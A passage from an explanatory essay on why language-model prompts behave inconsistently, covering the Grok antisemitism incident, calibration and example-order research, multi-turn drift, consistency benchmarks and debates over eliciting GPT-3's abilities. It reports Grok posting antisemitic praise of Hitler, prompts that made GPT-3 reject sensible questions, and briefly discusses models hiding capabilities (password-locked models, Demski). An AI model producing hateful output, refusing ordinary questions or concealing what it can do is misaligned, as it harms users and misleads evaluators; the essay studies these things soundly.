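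The same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, including praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI paused the chatbot's replies that evening and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company traced the problem to a software update late on 7 July that brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours.

xAI says it experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

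None of these lines is an instruction to write hateful posts, and the second would look harmless in most settings, because matching the tone of a friendly question gives a friendly answer. But when Grok is answering an antisemitic rant, matching the tone gives more antisemitism. GPT-3 tended to match the tone of its input without any instruction, and the old lines seem to have brought that tendency back in Grok, despite training meant to suppress it. Testing the prompt on polite posts would not have revealed the problem.

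xAI's explanation leaves out the permission to be politically incorrect, which the company had added deliberately a few days earlier. It removed that line from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, according to The Decoder. Both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July, so both may have contributed.

Another reason, according to Musk, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In general, hostile text in the context can override a developer's instructions, whatever they say. A filter that checked each reply before Grok posted it could have caught many of the worst ones, even with the faulty instructions in place.

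On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying and failing to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt. In the post, which Maginative quotes, he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and said the next one would be better. A New York Times analysis gives some support to the idea that the prompt had limits. The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, especially those on government and the economy, but that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

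## Why does a prompt that works once fail the next time?

The same instructions about tone led Grok to give good replies to some posts and bad replies to others. Because sampling is random, a prompt can also fail on an input where it worked before. A prompt that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%). Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row.

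Rewriting a prompt until it works makes this problem worse. If every version has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten will work. The user will probably credit the last change in wording, but that version still has an 80% chance of failing on the next attempt.

At a temperature of zero, a prompt that fails on an input will usually keep failing on it, but a small change to the text can still turn a success into a failure.

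### The same examples in a different order

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to label. They took whichever label had the higher probability, so the choice involved no randomness. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, changing only the order of the four examples moved accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than a coin toss, to 93.4%.

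The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, but not on every task. When it judged whether one text implied another, its accuracy averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points across different sets of four examples. Adding examples did not always help. When the model sorted questions into six kinds, doubling the examples from four to eight lowered its average accuracy from 60.2% to 45.6%.

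Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases:

- GPT-3 favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. When the small model had to complete factual statements, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.
- It favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the small model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
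- It favours words that are common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The first bias explains why one example can be worse than none. The small model's accuracy on the encyclopedia entries fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

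### Correcting the bias

All three biases tend to push the probabilities towards certain answers whatever the question is. Zhao and colleagues measure this push by giving the model a question with no content. They keep the instructions and examples, put "N/A" where the new review would go, and note the probability of each label. With one prompt, GPT-3 called "N/A" positive with a probability of 61.8%, when an unbiased model would give 50%. For a real review, they then divide each label's probability by the one it got for "N/A":

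score(label) = p(label | examples, review) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

The corrected answer is the label with the highest score. Suppose GPT-3 gives a new review a 58% probability of being positive. The positive score is 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and the negative score is 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". With two labels, this raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, the researchers averaged the probabilities from three inputs without content. Even a random string of letters worked well as an input.

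This correction, called contextual calibration, raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four examples in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. On some tasks it made hardly any difference. The researchers say it reduces but does not remove the need to test different prompts.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities and works best with a short list of possible answers. For longer answers, the researchers corrected only the first token. The method can remove the model's general preference for "Positive", but it can't help if the prompt leaves the model unable to tell good reviews from bad ones.

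### Good orders do not transfer

An order of examples that works well on one model may work badly on another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The orders' rankings on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on the largest GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05). One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The bad orders mostly made the model give nearly every input the same label. Calibration raised accuracy, but the results still varied widely with the order.

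The researchers therefore developed a way to choose an order without extra labelled examples. They prompt the model with each order and have it write new examples. They pool these examples, discard the labels, and have the model label the whole pool using each order. They then prefer the orders that produce the most even mix of labels. Across 11 tasks, this and a related method improved accuracy by a relative 13%. Favouring an even mix avoids orders that give everything the same label, but it could lead to a poor choice for a user whose real data mostly share one label.

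*Order Matters* (2025) also reported that the order of examples has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

### Instructions for the wrong task

A prompt sometimes works for reasons other than its instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked the right question, while others asked a different one, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did about as well with the wrong question or the cooking remark as with the right question. It did much worse only when the prompt put the two sentences side by side with no other words.

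A person who saw 16 solved examples might also work out the task and ignore a strange instruction, so this result alone doesn't show that GPT-3 misunderstood anything. Stronger evidence comes from a test without examples on T0++, an instruction-trained model with 11 billion parameters that had not been trained on this kind of task. It scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether the first sentence justified the second and when it asked whether the second sentence was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones.

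The choice of answer words affected accuracy more than the instructions did. A small model called ALBERT, trained on 32 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 22.2 points less accurate when "no" meant that it followed and "yes" that it did not. Even with "agree" and "disagree", the model did much worse than with "yes" and "no". A user who keeps the instruction but changes the answer words may therefore break a prompt that worked.

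### Colons, capitals and spaces

Changing a prompt's formatting can affect accuracy even when every word stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details, such as whether "Passage" was in capitals or had a colon after it. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, was 76 points. With the instruction-trained GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats and found a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

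A prompt format that worked well with one model often worked badly with another. In two of the model pairs compared, when one model beat the other by at least two points, changing the format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time. Someone who tests two models with a single format may therefore choose the wrong model.

### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Some of these differences may come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests accept only an answer in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" without letting the model write anything. A model that would have written the right answer in other words then counts as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) rescored the answers that seven instruction-trained models gave to 12 differently worded prompts, using another model to judge whether each answer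 meant the same as the correct one.

On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under the older scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point, and the ranking of the models became much more stable. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of the tests than of the models.

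This is convincing for average scores, but the same paper shows that individual answers were less stable. People checked the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six tests, under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The other 27% were answered correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. Answers were consistent for only 52% of the hardest science questions. The models always chose the most likely token, so these changes did not come from random sampling.

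Rewording a prompt can change individual answers but leave average accuracy about the same, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out. If a new wording fixes ten answers and breaks ten others, accuracy stays the same, but a user who asks one of the second ten questions will now get a wrong answer.

The reply also applies less well to GPT-3 in 2021. In the film-review test, the examples showed that the answer should be "Positive" or "Negative", so a wrong label was usually a real mistake rather than a correct answer in an unexpected form.

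### Instructions that drop out or fade

In a long conversation, the instructions may no longer be in the model's input. AI Dungeon used only about 1,000 of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process. If each turn of a game adds 100 tokens, the opening will drop out of the prompt after about ten turns. A ban on magic in the first paragraph, however clearly written, then has no effect on the next sentence. A program can copy the ban back into every prompt, but this leaves less room for the story.

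Current context windows are more than a hundred times larger, so instructions now drop out of them much less often. But an instruction that stays in the context can still lose its influence as other text accumulates. For example, the words "award winning" above a story can have less effect as the story gets longer.

To measure this fading, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) pairs each system prompt with a test question and a small program that scores, from 0 to 1, how well the answer follows the prompt. For the instruction to always be joyful, the question is about the model's most disappointing experience, and the program measures how positive the answer sounds. For the instruction to answer in French, the question is about tourism in London, and the program measures how much of the answer is in French.

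Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal states of three open models along a scale that separates the assistant persona from other roles. The models generally stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding, but often drifted away from it, or started further from it, in conversations about philosophy or therapy. A developer who tests a system prompt only on coding questions could miss this drift. But the scale measures a model's internal state, not how often the model breaks an instruction.

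### When the facts arrive one at a time

Users often leave out details at first and add them later. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. They split complete requests into pieces and had another model play the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. The models averaged 90% when they got the whole request at the start, but 65% when the same information arrived in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations with only two turns.

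One of the requests is about a boy called Jay who makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. The last piece of the request adds that two melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it gets that piece will give three hours, and must then replace an answer that is already in its context.

The researchers ran each task many times and compared the best and worst results. Compared with complete requests, the best results were only slightly worse, but the gap between best and worst was much larger. The models could still do the tasks, but less consistently. They tended to guess missing details, give a final answer too early, and keep relying on it after new information had contradicted it. A conversation counted as a success if any of the model's attempts along the way was correct, so the scoring was lenient in that respect.

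In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversation mainly because they misread what users want, not because they lack ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even the leading models do worse when information arrives in pieces, but that training can remove most of the gap. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer split requests the way they answer complete ones. On split requests, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete requests.

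### The model's own words as evidence

A model may rely too much on its earlier answers because it treats its own text as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a puzzle. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. The model correctly learns that any box the expert opens contains the prize.

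Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will assign a probability of 100% to the prize being in that box, when the true probability is still 50%. The model can infer where the prize is from an expert's choice, but not from its own random choice until it looks inside the box.

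In probability theory, *conditioning* on an action a means treating it as something observed, while do(a) means the model chose it. The symbol θ stands for the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and o for what happens after the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

observed: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
chosen: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would take action a. It should count only if the person who acted knew θ.

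The researchers also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six (0.6 / 0.1). The odds therefore double overall, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

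In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three runs that used conditioning settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs that treated the model's actions as choices, the model was playing machine 1 most of the time by the end.

### One slip makes the next one likelier

A language model like GPT-3 has the same problem because it reads every token in the same way, whoever wrote it. Here θ might be the kind of writer the user has in mind. Suppose that, after a good prompt, the model's probabilities are 95% for a careful writer, who makes a mistake in 1% of sentences, and 5% for a careless one, who makes a mistake in 20%. These figures are invented. The chance of a mistake in the next sentence is then

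0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 2%

If the model writes a mistake, it treats the mistake as evidence about the writer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 5% to 51%, and the chance of a mistake in the next sentence rises to about 11%. After two mistakes in a row, that chance is 19%. But the first mistake came from a random draw, and what the user wants hasn't changed. If the model treated the mistake as its own output instead of as evidence about the writer, the chance of another would stay at 2%.

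*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models do worse on long tasks when the context contains their earlier errors. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, and it used up the context faster. Showing them only the most recent turns helped significantly. But this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything earlier, so it would be a bad solution for a story whose rules are in the first paragraph.

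Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect is small when the rest of the context already makes θ clear. If a long, specific prompt lowers the probability of the careless writer from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of a mistake after one slip falls from about 11% to about 1.4%. Users can also delete a bad sentence before continuing, which removes the evidence.

Training could address the cause directly. In the method the paper proposes, the model acts, and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. The model learns to predict the expert's choice even after making a mistake. Recorded text isn't enough, because it doesn't show how an expert would have continued from the model's mistakes.

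### Small failure rates over many turns

Even without this effect, small failure rates add up over a conversation. If a prompt keeps a chatbot in character in 95% of turns, and each turn is independent, the chance of 20 turns without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.5% per turn.

Failures are often not independent. If one mistake makes others more likely, mistakes will cluster in some conversations and leave more of the others free of them. A chatbot that succeeds in 95% of turns may then complete more 20-turn conversations without a failure than the 36% expected if failures were independent, but the conversations that do go wrong will contain more failures on average. Developers therefore need to count successful conversations as well as successful turns.

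### How consistent are current models?

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency in 18 models, including the leading ones of November 2026. Their exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would be right on a single try, on all four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a group, with four tries per question.

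| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a group had to be right. The gaps between models also grew, with Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and 29.4 points on groups.

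If every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score of 92.4% is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. For this model, asking the same question again rarely changes whether the answer is right, but asking a similar question sometimes does. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

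The models often failed on the same version of a question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers, so testing any one of them would have given little warning of the failures on the fourth.

These figures probably understate how consistent the models are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. More than half of the questions include an image, and mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, but the researchers did not test how consistent people were.

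Many of the models became more consistent when they were made to reason more before answering. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 74.3% of groups, compared with 92.4% at the setting in the table. The gains were largest for text and symbols and much smaller for images.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one it was given, or answered as if a false premise were true. For example, a model might give the standard answer to a famous riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition.

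## Does a failed prompt show that the model cannot do the task?

Reordering the four film reviews in a prompt could raise a version of GPT-3 from near chance to 93% accuracy, so a wrong answer may come from the prompt rather than from a limit of the model. Gwern (2020) made this point in a tweet on 17 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that when GPT-3 failed, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, so "the failure was mine".

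Gwern's page *GPT 3* gives reasons to doubt that a failed prompt shows the model cannot do a task. On a test called Word in Context, GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's evaluation, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Before blaming the model for an error, Gwern wanted to rule out four other causes: a context window that was too short, a poor prompt, unlucky sampling, and the division of text into tokens, which hides the spelling of words from the model.

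He also argued that people, like models, need good prompts. A child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but can hardly pass one by accident. In surveys, about 4% of people may agree that lizard people rule the earth, but we don't conclude that they can't think. The comparison is imperfect because someone who gives that answer may also hold a job and raise children, which is ample evidence that they can think. In 2020, outsiders had little except GPT-3's outputs to judge it by.

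### Can anyone refute a claim of ability?

If ten prompts fail, a defender of the model can always say that an eleventh would have worked. So the maxim, taken literally, makes it impossible to refute any claim that a model can do a task, even a false claim.

One solution is to limit which prompts count. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that showing a model lacks a capability is still difficult, because a prompt that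 works may be hard to find.

Difficult is not impossible, though. Failures can't prove that an ability is absent, but they can make it unlikely. Suppose the chance that a model has some ability is 50%, and that if it does, one reasonable prompt in five will bring it out. After ten failures with independent prompts, the chance is

0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 10%

If only one prompt in 100 would work, the same ten failures lower the chance that the model can do the task from 50% to about 47%. So people who disagree about what a failure shows may be disagreeing about how rare working prompts can be. Failures on ten slight rewordings of one prompt are also much weaker evidence than failures on ten different approaches.

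One correct answer in several tries also does very little to prove that a model can do a task. A model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions will be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time.

One could reply to Gwern that an ability nobody can call up reliably has little practical use. That is fair if each user has to search for a working prompt again for every question, but less fair if one person can find a prompt that works for a whole class of questions and publish it. The reply also fails when the ability is dangerous, because a developer who wants to know whether a model could help with an attack has to worry about even the one user in a thousand who finds a prompt that works.

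### "Yo be real"

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which he asked the model ordinary questions, which it mostly answered well, and then absurd ones. It replied that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to say that a question was nonsense or to answer "I don't know."

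Lacker's prompt was the one OpenAI suggested for questions and answers. It contained five factual questions, each followed by a straight answer. For a base model, that is strong evidence that the text is a quiz page, where every question gets an answer. Lacker himself pointed out that the prompt had no examples of nonsense and linked to prompts that did better. Many people who cited his post left this out. In a discussion titled *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Gwern complained that critics kept linking to the post as proof of the model's stupidity.

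Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote one of the better prompts. It introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, then gave two examples of nonsense questions. The prompt worked, although Cammarata said he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

Arram Sabeti then tested Cammarata's prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 again answered "yo be real" to the question about bonks, but the token "yo" had a probability of 36%, and the runner-up, which led to "A quoit has two bonks", had 17.5%. Sabeti used a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3 would have started with "yo" only about one time in three.

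For the main test he wrote a longer prompt with 13 solved questions, five of them nonsense. One of his first questions was how a computer hard drive works, and GPT-3 told him to be real. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and how a radio works, and the mistake disappeared. These are the final counts:

| Type of question | Correctly sorted |
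|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Rarer or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible questions about impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions nobody can answer | 5 of 10 |
| **All sensible questions** | **29 of 36** |
| **Nonsense questions** | **14 of 15** |

The only nonsense question that GPT-3 treated as sensible asked for the volume of a square. People make this mistake too. The counts cover only whether GPT-3 recognised a question as sensible, not whether it answered correctly, so its answer that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox counts as a success.

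The totals leave out 13 more sensible questions. Five of them, such as how many eyes a chicken has, resembled nonsense questions from the test, and GPT-3 answered all five. The other eight resembled the nonsense examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Adding all 13 lowers its success rate on sensible questions from 81% to 73%. The prompt had taught GPT-3 to recognize some nonsense, since it caught many absurd questions unlike any of the examples, but it had also led GPT-3 to reject sensible questions that resembled the examples.

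### The same argument in 2022

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter revived the criticism in *The Economist* in 2022. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 questions such as what the world record is for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter concluded from its confident replies that there was a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's flashy surface.

LessWrong user rictic replied with a new version of the earlier trick, instructing GPT-3 to answer questions about things that actually happened and to say "yo be real" to nonsense. The user chose by coin flip whether each question would be real or nonsense, and published the first and only attempt. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. The model was the instruction-trained text-davinci-002, so this result is only weak evidence about the base model that Lacker had used.

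Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones (Davis, 2022). He also thought the instructions were unclear, because people say things like "be real" in response to meaningful questions that nobody could be expected to answer. He therefore allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave one example of each and published all 25 questions he asked.

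GPT-3 labeled three meaningful questions as nonsense, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" to 14, some of them easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It answered only seven, five of them correctly. But it also responded that it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother and told Davis to be real about the name of his pet lobster, which is the distinction he wanted. Davis concluded that GPT-3 was probably doing better than chance but certainly not reliable.

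When Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's original instructions, the ones that had received "I don't know" now received wrong answers. So the extra option prevented some false statements, but it also caused many unnecessary refusals.

Commenters on rictic's post found the same trade-off. With the original instructions, one of them asked for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, a sensible question, and got "yo be real". Asked for the number of chromosomes in a ginkgo cell, GPT-3 answered "40", which is wrong. With a "don't know" option, it chose that option for both questions. When the commenter repeated them in a new session with the same instructions, GPT-3 again treated the Harding question as nonsense.

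Another commenter had the service generate 20 completions and return the most probable one. GPT-3 now answered five hard questions in a row by saying there was no record of the matter, which was mostly a good answer. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 already had the ability and that bad sampling had hidden it. But each reply was in the context for the next, so GPT-3 may partly have been repeating a phrase. It also rejected the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla as nonsense, though it had earlier correctly answered "No".

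### How much a warning gives away

A further comment explains why the two sides could disagree about the same replies. Questions in ordinary text are almost never nonsense, so a model should start with a very low probability that the next one is, which the commenter guessed to be one in 10,000. A warning in the prompt that some questions are nonsense might raise this to one in three. To raise the probability to 80%, the model would then need evidence eight times as likely to appear if the question is nonsense than if it makes sense, compared with about 40,000 times as likely without the warning.

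Without understanding anything, a program could get a factor of eight from crude clues, such as how rarely "Egypt" and "transported" occur together in sensible text. A factor of 40,000 requires something closer to knowing what Egypt is. On this view, the prelude makes the task much easier, and success with it does not answer Hofstadter, who wanted the model to object without a hint.

This argument assumes that GPT-3 failed to object because it had considered the question and judged it sensible. But a base model continuing a quiz page could also answer because the characters in such text rarely object to anything. It would then produce an answer even if it could detect nonsense perfectly. The prelude addresses both possible causes at once, so the experiments could not separate them. The English Channel question was also less absurd than it looked. Commenters pointed out that a Sudanese refugee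 had walked almost the whole way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

At the end of 2022, one commenter reported that the new ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's questions without any prelude.

### 157 tests of common sense

Davis had been in a similar dispute two years earlier, alongside the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. Their paper *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests from August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

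Their best-known example is a short story in which "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. You can't smell it because you have a cold, but you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had learned which words follow which, but not that grape juice is a drink.

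Marcus and Davis rightly describe their totals as "essentially meaningless". They designed the tests to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and kept only those it got wrong. They kept no record of the ones it got right, so nobody knows how many they discarded. GPT-3 then passed 45% of the tests that AI Dungeon had failed. Part of this improvement probably came from the different model and settings, and part from luck, because some answers that were wrong by chance the first time would be right the second.

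Critics also objected to the prompts. Most read like the middle of a story, so a base model continues them as stories. In one, you have no spoon and try to drink cold soup with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 had you ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. One blogger replied that nobody drinks soup with their eyeglasses, so the prompt was already unrealistic. The juice story has the same problem. The narrator mentions that you can't smell the drink, which hints at poison, so death is a good guess about the plot even though grape juice wouldn't kill you.

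The list supports Marcus and Davis's case better than their totals do. They also ran the grape juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the juice. At a temperature of zero, the drinker ended up dead or in hospital in every version. They counted the bleach version as a success, but the model predicted disaster for grape juice too, so the bleach result is not evidence that it can tell bleach is dangerous. Comparing matched prompts reveals more than any one result alone.

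Summers-Stay's preferred settings, which allow more randomness, changed many of the results. With bleach in the glass, the model now wrote that the drink "tastes OK". In another test, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo when you were born. With randomness set to zero, the model wrote that you were born in Barcelona, but with Summers-Stay's settings it wrote Tokyo.

Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the prompts, so they did it themselves. When they introduced the juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They wrote that an optimist would take any such success as a sign that GPT-3 has the knowledge somewhere. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer. Someone who wants advice about drinks therefore can't rely on GPT-3. But the correct answer doesn't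 show whether GPT-3 had the information about grape juice, since a guess between two answers is right half the time.

### A better prompt for translation

Translation gives clearer evidence that a prompt can cause a low score, because a model can't translate a set of French sentences well by luck. Reynolds and McDonell tried OpenAI's format and their own plain "French:" and "English:" labels on two GPT-3 models. The scores are in BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

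| Prompt | Smaller model (Babbage) | Larger model (Curie) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain format, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain format, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On the larger model, the plain prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten examples to the plain prompt made no difference. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples often show the model which task to do rather than teach it how. Ten sentence pairs are hardly enough to teach anyone French. A single example made results worse, because GPT-3 tended to treat it as the start of a story and carry its content into the next answer.

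Anyone who saw only the score of 18.7 would have badly underestimated the larger model. But the finding doesn't show that plain prompts beat examples in general. On the smaller model, OpenAI's ten examples did slightly better. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task and did not test the largest GPT-3. In the original GPT-3 paper, a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be the same as Curie scored 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than anything in the table.

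### Does GPT-3 withhold what it knows?

A model might also fail because it has the ability and something in its training leads it to hide it. Demski (2020), in *How "honest" is GPT-3?*, raised this after reading a conversation in which Gwern asked the model for puns about cats. GPT-3 offered "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and explained that one can replace the word "fish" with "cats". Demski saw three possibilities:

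- GPT-3 makes puns and explains them by separate methods, both bad, so that its explanations have nothing to do with its jokes.
- It draws on one poor understanding of puns for both, and its explanations are as good as it can manage.
- It understands puns well and imitates a person who explains them badly.

He thought the first was the most likely. The third is the same idea as his later remark that GPT-3 hides its intelligence when it copies misspellings.

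Gwern gave GPT-3 several well-explained puns and then asked it about others, but it failed "abysmally". When asked about the pun that a door is not a door when it is ajar, it explained that a jar is a container and that an open door is open, like a container. Gwern concluded that GPT-3 "just doesn't understand puns", probably because its tokens hide how words sound and are spelt.

He wrote this nine days before his tweet, inferring from samples that the model lacked the knowledge. The inference was reasonable, since he had tried many puns with good examples in the prompt and had an explanation of why the ability would be missing. In another case he looked at the probabilities. He gave GPT-3 a task called parity, where the answer is 0 or 1, and its probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50% each however many examples he added. A bad prompt or unlucky sampling often leaves some trace of the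 right answer in the probabilities, but there was none here.

None of this rules out Demski's third possibility, because a model imitating someone bad at puns would fail in the same way. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested a mild version of it, in which GPT-3 might be imitating older AIs, because Gwern's prompts labelled the speaker as an AI and most older text by AIs makes little sense. Gwern had noticed no drop in quality when a prompt mentioned an AI, and thought real conversations with old chatbots were too rare in the training text to matter.

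Demski proposed training the model further on making puns and checking whether its explanations of puns also improved. If they did, the two tasks would probably rely on the same understanding. Nobody in the discussion could try this because outsiders could not fine-tune GPT-3 in 2020.

### Asking for the truth

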